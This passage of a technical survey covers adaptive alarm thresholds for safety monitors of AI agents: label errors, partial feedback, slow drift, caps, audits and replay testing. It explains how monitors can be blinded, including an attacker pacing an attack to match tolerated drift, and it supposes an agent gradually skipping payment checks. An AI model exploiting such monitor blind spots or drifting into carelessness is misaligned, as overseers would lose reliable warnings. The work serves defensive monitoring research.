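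Unlike with their predictor, whether a monitor raised an alarm is always known, so only the safety label can be wrong. Under the safe-only rule, the number of alarms among runs *labelled* safe therefore stays within 21 of its target however bad the labels are, but the true false-alarm rate has no such guarantee.

Suppose that, during the wave of forged emails, reviewers mistake a fifth of the dangerous runs for safe ones. Alarms on those runs then count as false alarms, so the threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.76 and the detection rate falls from 70% to 61%. Reviewers who trust the monitor too much make the opposite error. If they label a fifth of its false alarms as dangerous, the recorded false-alarm rate is 10% but the true rate is 12.2%.

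*Streaming Failure Forecasting* flipped a fifth of the outcomes in one test, and the ranking got worse on all five simulated test suites. But only the scoring model received the flipped outcomes. The threshold still received the correct ones, so the test doesn't show how wrong labels would affect false alarms. The same applies to the study's tests with late and missing outcomes.

### Labels for a random sample

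Labelling every run is expensive, so the company might have its reviewers judge a random sample. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt the update rule to this case:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta}{p_t}\,(e_t-\alpha)\,\mathrm{obs}_t.$$

Here obs is 1 if a label arrives and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that it arrives. The operator must know p, and p must be above zero. Dividing by p makes each labelled case also represent similar cases that nobody labelled. If the company reviewed half its runs with foreign suppliers and 5% of the rest, an unweighted rule would tune the threshold mostly to the runs with foreign suppliers.

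The division also makes the steps larger. With η = 0.05 and p = 5%, one reviewed false alarm would raise q by 0.9, almost the whole scale. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they forecast Amazon's stock price with labels on 10% of days. Large step sizes produced very wide prediction intervals, while smaller ones gave much narrower intervals and kept coverage near the target.

They state their bound for the error rate itself, but it can only hold on average over which cases get labels. A long stretch might by chance contain no labels, and a wrong threshold would stay wrong throughout. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) bound the expected error rate in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, and their bound loosens as the smallest labelling probability falls. For the company, suppose p is 5% and η is small enough that each reviewed run moves q as before. After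 10,000 safe runs, the expected false-alarm rate is within 4.2 percentage points of the target, compared with 0.21 when every run has a label.

### Reviewing only the alarms

The company's reviewers open only the logs that raised alarms. If only labelled safe runs move the threshold q, each one is a false alarm and raises q by 0.045. Safe runs that raise no alarm are never labelled, so they never lower it. Nine false alarms raise q from 0.60 to above 1. The monitor then permanently stops raising alarms, because it gets no more labels that could change q.

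The company could instead assume that every quiet run is safe. In an ordinary month this is nearly true, and the effect on the false-alarm rate is negligible. Even during the wave of forged emails, counting the missed runs as safe would lower the threshold only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the false-alarm guarantee would still hold reasonably well. But the assumption labels every missed dangerous run as safe, so the company can't use its records to measure how much danger the monitor misses.

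Finding misses requires reviewing some quiet runs, those that raised no alarm. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), people review every alarm and a random share p of quiet cases. The "dangerous" cases are inputs unlike anything in the training data. The method controls the miss rate, which the paper calls the false positive rate. Each miss found in the random sample counts as 1/p misses, or 20 at p = 5%. This weighting makes the estimated miss rate correct on average but very noisy.

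The system at first sends every case to a person. It then raises the threshold only as far as an upper bound on the miss rate allows. With high probability, the bound holds for all thresholds and times at once, provided the cases are independent and their distribution doesn't change.

The system takes longer to learn when dangerous cases are rare. With 100 candidate thresholds, a 5% target for misses and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires about 15,500 dangerous cases before any threshold qualifies. At 20 a month, the invoice company would need about 65 years to collect them, and people would have to review every run until then. Vishwakarma and colleagues ran their synthetic experiments with dangerous cases at 20% of the stream, which makes it easy to collect that many. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), also updates the score, but it still assumes correct expert labels and leaves changing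 data to future work.

Reviewing a 5% sample of the quiet runs could at least reveal that misses exist. But at 4 misses a month, reviewers would check almost 500 runs a month and find a miss only about once every five months.

Other methods keep a guarantee without labels for the cases the monitor decides itself. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) uses safety monitoring as an example. A monitor either decides a case itself or passes it to a person or a stronger model, and only the cases it passes on get labels. The method passes on cases at random and uses their labels to estimate how every candidate threshold would have done. For a stream of 10,000 cases, it would request about 464 labels.

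The guarantee is that the expected share of correct prediction sets falls short of a chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the stream gets longer. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing queries more cleverly can't improve the guarantee in the worst case. However, the guarantee assumes the stream was fixed in advance. An attacker who changes tactics after watching the monitor's responses would violate that assumption. The guarantee also concerns the average over all cases, so it wouldn't bound the detection rate when dangerous cases are rare.

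*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers a predictor that receives the right answer only when its prediction set contains that answer. Earlier methods for such partial feedback needed independent cases from a single distribution, but this paper's method does not.

### Monitors that shape their own history

A monitor's decisions can also affect its later scores, even if its threshold never moves. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule industrial maintenance. A model estimates an engine's remaining life from a window of sensor readings covering the latest 30 cycles. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle with each cycle that passes. The monitor compares each estimate with the last k estimates it accepted for that engine and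 scores how far the new one breaks this pattern. If the score is too high, the monitor rejects the window and passes the decision to a person.

Rejected windows don't enter the history, which keeps bad readings out. But if the estimate has genuinely shifted, the monitor keeps comparing new windows with old estimates, so one rejection can lead to several in a row.

The usual calibration scores clean windows while the monitor accepts all of them, then sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores are above it. On 100 test engines with k = 5, the deployed monitor then rejected 14.0% of clean windows. For the engine at the 90th percentile, it rejected a third. Two of the calibration's assumptions had failed. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they aren't exchangeable, and the calibration scores came from a history without rejections.

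Arunkumar and colleagues fix this by treating an engine's whole trajectory as the case. They run the actual monitor on each calibration trajectory from an empty history, rejections included, record the share of windows it rejects, and apply conformal risk control to those shares. A higher threshold can cause more rejections, because accepting one extra window changes the history for all later ones. For each candidate threshold, they therefore use the highest rejection share found at that threshold or any higher one.

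This calibration required raising the thresholds by at least 40%. The monitor then rejected 3.4% of clean windows, and 8.4% for the engine at the 90th percentile. With k = 30, the original calibration already gave 2.7% and needed no correction, so the size of the problem depends on how much history the monitor uses.

Higher thresholds reduce detection. The clearest example comes from simulated engines observed until they failed, with k = 30. Trajectory calibration reduced false rejections from 9.8% to 3.3%, but a tampered reading could then trigger needless maintenance without being rejected in 12.3% of healthy windows, up from 7.6%.

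The guarantee holds on average over engines, and the minimum of 19 cases for a 5% target now means 19 whole trajectories. Those trajectories must also resemble the ones in deployment. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on smoothly behaving simulated engines and deployed on engines that switched between operating conditions, the average over ten repetitions was still 4.0%, but one repetition reached 6.1%.

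An adaptive threshold can create the same kind of loop through its labels. If the invoice company halts every run that raises an alarm, it may never learn whether those runs would have been safe. Under the safe-only rule, only runs without an alarm would then move the threshold, and q would fall until every run raised an alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* tests a partial remedy in which a random half of the alarmed episodes continue and count double. The ranking hardly changed, but the threshold still received every outcome, so the test did not examine this loop. The company also cannot let half of the suspicious payments go through, so it would need reviewers to judge from the log what a halted run was about to do.

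Calibrating on whole trajectories could in principle cover such loops too, if each trajectory were a complete deployment with its own moving threshold. A vendor that runs the same monitor for 100 similar customers might have enough trajectories to do this. The invoice company has only one, because it runs one agent in one continuous stream.

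## Slow changes that an adaptive threshold can absorb

Suppose the invoice company's agent keeps notes from one task to the next, and mistakes slowly build up in them. Each week it skips a few more of the checks it should make before paying a supplier. The scoring model works as intended, so scores rise along with the danger. A fixed threshold would trigger more and more alarms. The all-runs rule responds to the extra alarms by raising q for as long as the scores climb, so the alarm rate stays near 10% while the agent gets worse.

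If the scores climb because a software update has made the logs longer, the rule responds in the same way, and in this case the company wants that response. The rule uses only whether each score was above q, so it can't treat the two situations differently.

In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Abdou-Raouf Atarmla calculates how many extra alarms a lasting rise in scores can produce under the basic update rule without labels. The paper is a single-author preprint with results tested only in simulation, but the main derivations are short enough to check by hand. The examples below use a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, and measure scores in standard deviations from the average of ordinary runs. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, 10% of them exceed 1.28.

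### Alarms after a sudden jump

Adding up the updates showed earlier that the number of alarms above the target equals the threshold's movement divided by the step size η. Suppose a fault permanently raises every score by h, and two copies of the monitor process the same runs, one with the fault and one without. Once the faulty copy's threshold is h higher than the other's, the two copies raise alarms at the same rate, because their thresholds are at the same height relative to their scores. By then, the faulty copy has raised h/η more alarms than the other.

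The thresholds do reach that point. While their relative heights differ by more than one step, some run will eventually score between them. That run raises an alarm only in the copy with the relatively lower threshold, so that threshold rises by 0.045 while the other falls by 0.005, and the gap shrinks by 0.05. Atarmla proves that the number of extra alarms ends up within 1 of h/η if the random variation in scores is independent from run to run and can take any value.

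A jump of one standard deviation therefore produces about 20 extra alarms, and a jump of four produces about 80. The alarm rate then returns to 10%, even if the fault persists.

On the company's scale from 0 to 1, q has a range of 1.05, so no fault can add more than 21 alarms. This limit and the long-run guarantee come from the same equation.

### Alarms during a slow rise

If scores rise by c per run, the threshold has to rise by c per run to keep up. With an alarm rate of r, it rises by an average of η(r − α) per run. Setting the two equal gives

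$$r=\alpha+\frac{c}{\eta}.$$

The formula does not include the size of the rise so far. With c = 0.001, the alarm rate settles at 12%. The table compares this rate with that of a threshold fixed at 1.28.

| Runs since the rise began | Rise so far (standard deviations) | Alarm rate, fixed threshold | Alarm rate, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 39% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 76% | 12% |
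| 4,000 | 4 | 99.7% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 8 | almost 100% | 12% |

The company's agent completes 8,000 runs in about 24 days. Over that time, the fixed threshold would raise about 6,670 alarms. The adaptive threshold would raise about 960, only 160 more than it would with no fault.

The formula holds as long as c is below 0.045, the most that the threshold can rise in one run. If c is 0.045 or higher, the alarm rate goes to 100%. The company's scores would have to climb 15 standard deviations a day to rise faster than the threshold can. Reviewers would also notice many slower faults, since the alarm rate is already 50% at c = 0.02.

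The monitor recovers slowly after the agent is repaired. After a rise of 8 standard deviations, q is a little above 9, and it falls by only 0.005 per quiet run. The monitor would therefore raise almost no alarms for about the next 1,200 runs, and for most of that time it would miss a dangerous run that scored 4.

### What the simulations found

Atarmla ran the update rule on normally distributed scores. For six jumps between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations, each repeated 50 times, the number of extra alarms was exactly h/η in every repetition. A jump of 0.53, which is not a whole number of steps, produced 10 or 11 extra alarms, close to the predicted 10.6. For slow rises at five speeds, the alarm rates matched the formula to four decimal places.

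In another simulation, a jump of 4 standard deviations briefly pushed the recent alarm rate to 26%, but a slow rise to 8 standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

This agreement confirms the algebra. It is no evidence about how often real agents develop faults of this shape.

An operator can catch some slow rises by watching the alarm rate, because an adaptive monitor's alarm rate normally varies little. Its standard deviation over 800 cases is 0.40 percentage points, which the usual binomial formula overestimates at 1.06. Atarmla compared two warning levels for the recent alarm rate, one based on each figure. Neither gave a false warning in 40 streams without a fault. When a slow rise added 1.2 points to the alarm rate, the level based on 0.40 caught it in all 40 streams and the binomial level caught it in none. When the rise added 2 points, the binomial level caught it in 97% of streams.

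With the binomial method, the speed of a rise affected detection more than its size. In a further test, the method missed most rises that added 1.6 points, even when they reached 16 standard deviations, but caught every rise that added 3.5 points or more.

The company could also plot q, since the surplus of alarms is just the movement of q in other units. The plot would show only that scores have gone up, though, and longer logs would produce the same plot.

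### Why a cleverer rule doesn't solve it

Suppose the company replaces these checks with a warning system that can use every past score in any way. The company requires that the system have at most a 10% chance of giving a false warning over the month if the scores drift harmlessly by up to 0.001 per run in either direction.

In one hypothetical month, the agent is fine but its logs get longer, which raises scores by 0.001 per run. In another, the logs get shorter, which lowers scores by 0.001 per run, but the agent's growing carelessness raises them by 0.002 per run, adding 20 standard deviations by the end of the month. Scores rise by 0.001 per run in both months, so a system that uses only scores must give a warning with the same probability in both. The company has capped that probability at 10%.

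Atarmla's general argument has three premises:

1. The system must tolerate every harmless drift up to some speed v, giving a false warning no more often than the target rate.
2. It has only the scores to go on, and their random variation is the same with the fault as without it.
3. The fault plus one tolerated drift adds up to another tolerated drift.

Therefore, no rule, whether it uses a fixed threshold, an adaptive threshold or a betting test, can flag the fault more often than the target rate. If tolerated drifts can go up or down at any speed up to v, this limit applies to exactly those faults that start from zero and change by at most 2v per run.

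This conclusion doesn't apply to the fixed threshold of 1.28 because that threshold doesn't tolerate drift. It would produce the same flood of alarms on longer logs.

A fault that pushes the total drift slightly beyond the tolerated speed can also stay hidden for a while. For normal noise, Atarmla shows that the chance of a warning is at most

$$\alpha+2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the distance between the actual path of the average score and the nearest tolerated path. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps.) If scores rise by 0.0011 per run and the company tolerates 0.001, no rule can exceed its false-warning rate by more than about 25 percentage points after 500 runs. After 2,000 runs the bound allows almost certain detection, though Atarmla does not show that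 any rule achieves it.

### How the step size sets the tolerance

The company may never choose v explicitly. If it treats an alarm rate between 8% and 12% as normal, the update rule tolerates any drift of up to 0.02η per run, so the step size η determines v. If the company then requires its other checks to tolerate the same drifts, those checks can also miss faults that drift up to twice that fast.

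| Step size η | Extra alarms after a jump of one standard deviation | Monthly rise that lifts the alarm rate only to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.2 standard deviations |

Smaller steps make slow faults more visible, but they also give reviewers more logs to read after a harmless change. For example, if longer logs raise every score by one standard deviation, reviewers have to read 1,000 extra logs at the smallest step size and 20 at the largest.

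### How well the premises hold

This is a worst-case argument because it requires the detector to tolerate *every* drift up to a given speed. Suppose harmless rises this fast occur in one month out of 200, and faults that look the same occur in one month out of 100. Then two in three such rises are faults, and the company should investigate all of them, even though some will be false warnings. Atarmla acknowledges that a detector can do better on average if the drifts that would hide a fault are rare, but prefers the worst case for certification, where a guarantee has to cover every permitted drift. Assuming the worst case is also safer against an attacker, who can choose the speed of an attack to match the company's ordinary drift.

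The argument fails when labels are verified, because they add information that the scores lack. Reviewers who read the logs would find careless payments in one month and only longer logs in the other. Under the safe-only rule, the careless runs wouldn't move q. This protection depends on correct labels. If reviewers compare each week's runs with those of the week before, they may accept a slow decline as normal, and the threshold will adapt to it. Even correct labels don't guarantee detection, and *Streaming Failure Forecasting* states that its bound covers only false alarms.

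The link between surplus alarms and threshold movement holds for any scores, independent or not, and the indistinguishability argument requires only that random variation be the same in both months. The exact result for jumps and the 0.40-point figure do assume independence. Agent runs often aren't independent because they come in clusters of similar tasks, so the company would have to measure the normal variation in its own alarm rate.

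A fault could also change the spread of scores, as well as their average. If carelessness raised the scores of one run in ten by a lot, the spread would widen. A rule that tracked the spread could detect this, provided that harmless drift never widens it in the same way.

The assumption that each run has only one score is probably the easiest to avoid. If the company also recorded the length of each log, it could check whether scores had risen among logs of equal length. Atarmla doesn't analyse several scores at once. The same reasoning would apply if the company had to tolerate every combination of drift across the scores, but few operators would need to.

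### Keeping a frozen monitor alongside

The company can keep the old threshold of 1.28 alongside the adaptive one. Reviewers would still open only the adaptive monitor's alarms, and the company would track the share of runs that score above 1.28. In the slow rise described above, that share goes from 10% to 39% within three days.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* provides the closest test, because it ran both kinds of threshold on the same scores for ten-option questions. After a harmful shift to philosophy questions, the fixed threshold's answer sets left out the right answer 48.6% of the time. The adaptive threshold's sets left it out 10.7% of the time, but they included an average of 8.9 of the ten options. A betting test on the fixed threshold's misses raised an alarm in every run on philosophy and computer science, but in none after a shift to business questions, where the fixed threshold's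 miss rate was only 6.7%.

The betting test could separate harmful from harmless shifts because it used the correct answers. The company's count of runs above 1.28 doesn't use them, and it would also rise if the logs got longer. The comparison tested sudden shifts, so it doesn't show how quickly the betting test would catch a slow one.

Frozen monitors also go out of date. On the recorded robot runs in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a frozen scoring model's AUROC fell from 0.62 on the task it had learned to 0.536 after an unannounced switch of task or robot policy. A model that kept learning reached 0.656 after the switch. If a frozen score no longer ranks dangerous runs above safe ones, a steady count above its threshold doesn't show that the monitor still works.

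A fixed baseline does not guarantee a timely warning either. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and compared the robots' prediction errors with a baseline recorded beforehand. At one intensity of corruption, a one-legged robot fell an average of 25 steps after the corruption began, before any detector reacted.

The same study doesn't show an adaptive threshold absorbing slow drift, because Hong's detectors did not adapt. Atarmla cites it as an observed case of slow drift being absorbed, since detection rates rose from near zero to near 100% as the corruption got faster. But each episode ended after at most 700 corrupted steps, so slower corruption was also smaller by the end, and the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of size.

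### Limiting how far the threshold can move

The company could also cap q, say at 2. During the slow rise, q reaches the cap after about 800 runs. The alarm rate then starts to climb, and 3,000 runs later it is above 95%.

The cap weakens the long-run guarantee. If A is the number of alarms in N runs and K is the total amount by which the cap has cut updates short, the surplus of alarms becomes

$$A-\alpha N=\frac{q_{N+1}-q_1+K}{\eta}.$$

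*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives correction terms of this kind for a version of adaptive conformal inference that keeps its working error level between 0 and 1. For the company, K/η is worth plotting because it counts the surplus alarms that the threshold did not absorb.

*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) gives an example where a cap does harm. During a long outage, a quantity that should rise with each failure reaches its limit and stops rising. In a safety monitor, the cap is meant to stop the threshold from rising with further alarms, but it also keeps the threshold from adjusting fully to large harmless changes. If longer logs raised every score by 2 standard deviations, half of all runs would raise an alarm until somebody raised the cap.

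Factories face a similar choice with control charts, which compare measurements of a production process with alarm limits. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020) note in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* that widening the limits reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. They instead delay updates to the chart's estimates, and report significantly better detection.

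In *Cautious learning*, Zago and Capizzi (2023) pause updates to their estimates when measurements look suspect, so that those measurements don't distort the estimates. This detects early and small shifts considerably better than continual updating does, and large, late shifts about as well. The company could likewise stop updating q whenever recent scores look suspicious, but a rise of 0.001 per run may not trigger the pause, because it looks unremarkable on any given day.

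### Testing for drift against a frozen reference

A drift test can't absorb a slow fault if its reference stays fixed, which is why *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses a fixed reference sample.

A frozen reference has a cost of its own, since a limited sample describes normal scores imprecisely. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use a betting test that ranks each new score against the reference sample. Each bet pays a penalty proportional to its size and to the uncertainty in that sample. With a 95% confidence band, the penalty for n reference scores corresponds to an error of

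$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

in the ranks. For 1,000 reference runs, this is 4.3 percentile points, so the test can only gain evidence on average once scores have shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations. For the company's 99 runs, the shift has to be about 0.5. A slow fault will pass either mark eventually.

The test must also detect a fault quickly when it starts after a long normal period. In an earlier version, the typical delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal cases. Liu, Prinster and Orabona start a new series of bets at every step and reserve a share of the initial money for each. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their test detected changes two to five times faster than earlier tests. Their experiments used simulated data and corrupted images.

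A test for any change in the scores doesn't meet the requirement to tolerate harmless drift. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* simulated three changes that altered the scores but caused no additional misses. A drift test on the scores raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of streams, respectively, while the test on labelled misses hardly reacted. Score-based tests can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports settings where only a small fraction of these tests detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

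Whichever test the company uses should run on the raw scores, not on the adaptive monitor's alarms. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied a related failure, in which an external test monitored the errors of a classifier that kept retraining itself. After changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, the classifier recovered so quickly that the test detected 0 of 100 changes. When they stopped the classifier from replacing its decision trees, the test detected 49. The missed warnings may have done little harm, because the classifier had recovered. An adaptive threshold, however, restores only the normal alarm rate, and the agent stays as careless as before.

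### Auditing what the threshold stopped flagging

Labelled audits can show whether a rise is harmless, but they take time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors a question-answering language model using a few human labels combined with labels from a second model. In one test, harder questions began at step 200 and the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the baseline did so at about step 530. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes a method that uses evidence of drift to set the size of each audit.

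The company can also focus its audit on the runs that adaptation has stopped flagging, which are those that score above the old threshold but below the current one. After a rise of 2 standard deviations, they make up about 64% of the traffic. If reviewers check a random sample of 60 of these runs and find them all safe, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group are dangerous, and it can keep the current threshold. If the reviewers find several careless payments, the company should restore the old threshold and repair the agent.

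An audit this small works for a fault that affects most runs, such as the agent's growing carelessness, but it would probably miss one that makes a single run in a thousand dangerous. The threshold wouldn't absorb such a rare fault, though, because so few runs would barely move q.

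## Testing an adaptive monitor by replaying a stream

Suppose the invoice company tests its adaptive monitor the way it tested the fixed one. It freezes the threshold q at its current value, 0.68, and scores 300 held-out safe runs in random order. If 24 of them trigger an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 8%. That rate is correct for a threshold of 0.68, but the monitor's threshold will change after the next run.

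Letting q move during the test doesn't help if the runs are still shuffled, because shuffling removes the change over time that the monitor should adapt to. Suppose the scores of safe runs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 before the March upgrade and between 0.1 and 0.9 after it, and the test set contains equal numbers of both. With the runs in their original order, the safe-only rule with a 10% target would hold q near 0.72 until March and then move it to about 0.82. With the runs shuffled, every stretch contains the same mixture, so q stays near 0.77 throughout.

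The company has to test the whole procedure (the scoring model, starting threshold, update rule and source of labels) by running it on cases in the order they arrived. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) gives the general reason, which is that the order of the data is related to their distribution. Ordinary cross-validation ignores that order, so *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) rules it out for streams. The company can still use a held-out set if it builds the procedure on earlier data and tests it on later data.

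The standard way to evaluate learning systems is *prequential* ("predictive sequential") *evaluation*, also known as test-then-train. Each new case first tests the system and then updates it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. A replay test applies this method to recorded cases.

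### The replay protocol

1. Write down the whole procedure, choose its settings on development streams, and lock them.
2. Build test streams from other recorded cases. Keep the cases in the order in which they happened, or arrange them in blocks with known changes between them.
3. Score each case with the monitor as it stands, and log the score, the threshold and the decision. Only then let the case update anything.
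4. Release each label to the monitor when it would have arrived in deployment, and withhold labels that would never have arrived.
5. Include stretches with no change, abrupt changes, slow changes, harmless changes and several changes at once.
6. Repeat the replay over many streams.
7. Run at least two other monitors on the same streams, one with a frozen threshold and one that resets its threshold on a fixed schedule.

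Updating the threshold before comparing the score with it can change the result. In the five-run example earlier, run 4 scored 0.64 against a threshold of 0.635 and raised an alarm, which lifted the threshold to 0.68. A program that updated the threshold first would record no alarm, because 0.64 is below 0.68. The error is worse if the monitor also relearns its score, because a case's score could then depend on that case's own outcome.

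To handle late labels, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps each case in a queue until its label arrives, then judges the prediction the model made when the case came in. By then, other labels may have improved the model, so a new prediction could overstate how well the model did at the time.

The person running the replay should know the true label of every case, including those the monitor missed, but the update rule should receive only the labels reviewers would have supplied. The company's reviewers have judged only the runs that raised alarms, so it needs to label a random sample of the other runs before its own logs are adequate for this test.

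A year of the company's logs is also only one stream, with one upgrade in it. To get more streams, the company can cut the logs into blocks and recombine them. Whole days make better blocks than single runs, since similar tasks tend to arrive together and shuffling single runs would break up those clusters. Streams built this way share many of their runs, so a hundred of them hold much less information than a hundred separate years.

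The comparison monitors should use the same scores as the adaptive monitor. Comparing it with a frozen threshold shows whether adapting helped. It may not have, since *Streaming Failure Forecasting* cites earlier work in which networks that adapted to unlabelled data often ended up, over long streams, worse than a network that never adapted. Comparing it with the scheduled reset shows whether updating after every case is better than choosing a new threshold once a month.

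Replay works well for a monitor that only observes runs. If an alarm halts a run, the company can imitate the resulting loss of information by withholding that run's label. But recorded attackers won't change their tactics in response to a threshold they never faced.

### Measures for a stream

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cumulative false-alarm rate | False alarms divided by safe cases since the start |
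| Worst-window false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate over any m safe cases in a row |
| Rate per condition | False-alarm rate and detection rate within each kind of change |
| Detection rate | Share of dangerous cases that raised an alarm at the threshold in force at the time |
| Delay | How far a dangerous run got before its alarm, with a miss counted as the whole run |
| Recovery time | Number of cases from a change until the false-alarm rate is back in a chosen band around the target and stays there |

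The cumulative rate reacts slowly to new problems. If 5% of the company's first 10,000 safe runs raise false alarms and then 40% of the next 200 do, the cumulative rate rises only to 5.7%. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) warns that thousands of old correct predictions can similarly hide several recent errors in a measure of accuracy, and recommends a sliding window or a fading average. A fading average multiplies the weight of every past case by a fixed factor, such as 0.99, each time a new one arrives. This avoids the sudden jump that a sliding window shows when an old burst of errors leaves the window.

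The worst window's false-alarm rate needs a baseline for comparison, because even a monitor with a constant true rate will show higher rates in some windows by chance. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the worst of 50 separate windows of 200 safe runs each will typically show about 15%. The company can find the baseline for its own window length by simulating a monitor with a constant 10% rate.

A window can also contain no dangerous cases. If 0.2% of runs are dangerous, 37% of windows of 500 runs have none, and their detection rate is zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria point out that software often prints 0 or 1 here, which creates artificial jumps in a monitoring chart. They instead report no value and keep a separate record of recent cases for each class. The company could, for example, calculate one rate over the last 200 safe runs and another over the last 50 dangerous ones.

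Unlike precision, the two separate rates don't change just because danger becomes more or less common. In Prati and de Faria's experiments, drift detectors based on the overall error rate raised excess false alarms when only the mix of classes changed, but a detector that tracked the two rates separately did not.

A live monitor never has labels for its latest cases. Prati and de Faria count each unlabelled case using the model's own class probabilities until its label arrives, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities. The method recovered the detection rate in some of their real data sets, but only partly corrected precision and the false-alarm rate.

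Recovery time depends heavily on the step size. Right after the upgrade in the example above, 22.5% of safe runs raise an alarm. With a step size of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is on average back within two percentage points of its 10% target after about 30 safe runs. With a step size of 0.001, this takes about 1,500 safe runs.

A monitor can recover its false-alarm rate without recovering its detection rate. If the upgrade leaves the scores of dangerous runs spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, then raising the threshold from 0.72 to 0.82 cuts detection from 70% to 45%. The replay should therefore report the detection rate before the upgrade and again after the false-alarm rate has recovered.

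### A robot monitor tested on streams

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (SFF) reports the most complete test of this kind for any monitor discussed here. Its robot monitor follows the safe-only rule and keeps relearning its score. The researchers tested it mainly on SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

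The monitor was designed on one suite of tasks and tested on five others. Each stream starts with 200 ordinary episodes, of which 140 are used to train the network and 60 to set the first threshold. Blocks of 60 episodes follow, each with one condition, such as dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera or worn fingers. One condition combines new light and new objects, and another only recolours the walls, which hardly affects the robot. The monitor receives no signal when a block begins.

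Each suite has three orders of conditions, and the researchers filled each order five times with different draws from the recorded episodes. That gives 85 changes of condition per suite, or 119 in the largest. They ran every stream with three random initializations of the network. For each monitor that needed tuning, they tried at most four settings on the development streams, which limits the advantage SFF could have gained from extra tuning.

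The table shows the AUROC for telling failed episodes from successful ones of the same task. Comparing only within a task stops a monitor from scoring well just by recognizing which tasks are hard.

| Test suite | Frozen scoring model | Reset when a drift test fires | SFF | SFF minus frozen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (primary test) | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 | +0.030 (−0.0004 to +0.063) |
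| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 | +0.050 (+0.017 to +0.081) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 | +0.021 (+0.005 to +0.037) |
| Spatial tasks, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 | +0.033 (+0.011 to +0.056) |
| Spatial tasks, retrained robot model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to +0.010) |

SFF ranked failures better on four of the five suites, but the gains were small and the primary test only just passed (one-sided p = 0.026). There was no gain on the remaining suite, where the researchers had fine-tuned the robot's model themselves. Learning also wasn't always the best option, since on LIBERO-Goal a fixed score that measured how unusual an episode looked reached 0.805, well above SFF.

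These AUROCs cover only episodes 21 to 60 of each block, so they leave out the period just after a change, when SFF's advantage was smaller on every suite. In the first block of each stream, before any change, learning made SFF's AUROC slightly lower than the frozen model's on four of the five test suites.

The false alarm rate stayed close to the 10% target, at 8.2% to 8.9% overall depending on the suite, and 10% to 12% in the first 20 episodes after a change. The exception was the combined change of light and objects, where the rate was 19% to 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for the same monitor with a frozen scoring model. The overall rate alone would have hidden this failure, because the few successes under the combined change contributed little to the average.

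The "frozen" monitor has a fixed scoring model, but its threshold moves by the same rule as SFF's. The main results therefore test whether relearning the score helps, but provide little evidence about whether moving the threshold does. One other monitor, SAFE, kept its alarm levels fixed, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% across suites. That suggests a moving threshold helps, but SAFE also has a different scoring model.

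The test also included only abrupt changes. It did not include a slow decline, the kind of change an adaptive threshold is most likely to adjust to and miss.

The researchers then replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four models. They recomputed each model's internal features from the recorded camera images, and used a task only if the median difference between the recomputed and recorded actions was within 2 degrees. Two versions of the robot models failed this check. Each stream switched without warning to another task or another version of the robot's model.

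SFF outperformed the frozen scoring model on all four robot models, averaging 0.656 against 0.536. Both were at 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF had risen to 0.71 and the frozen model was at 0.51.

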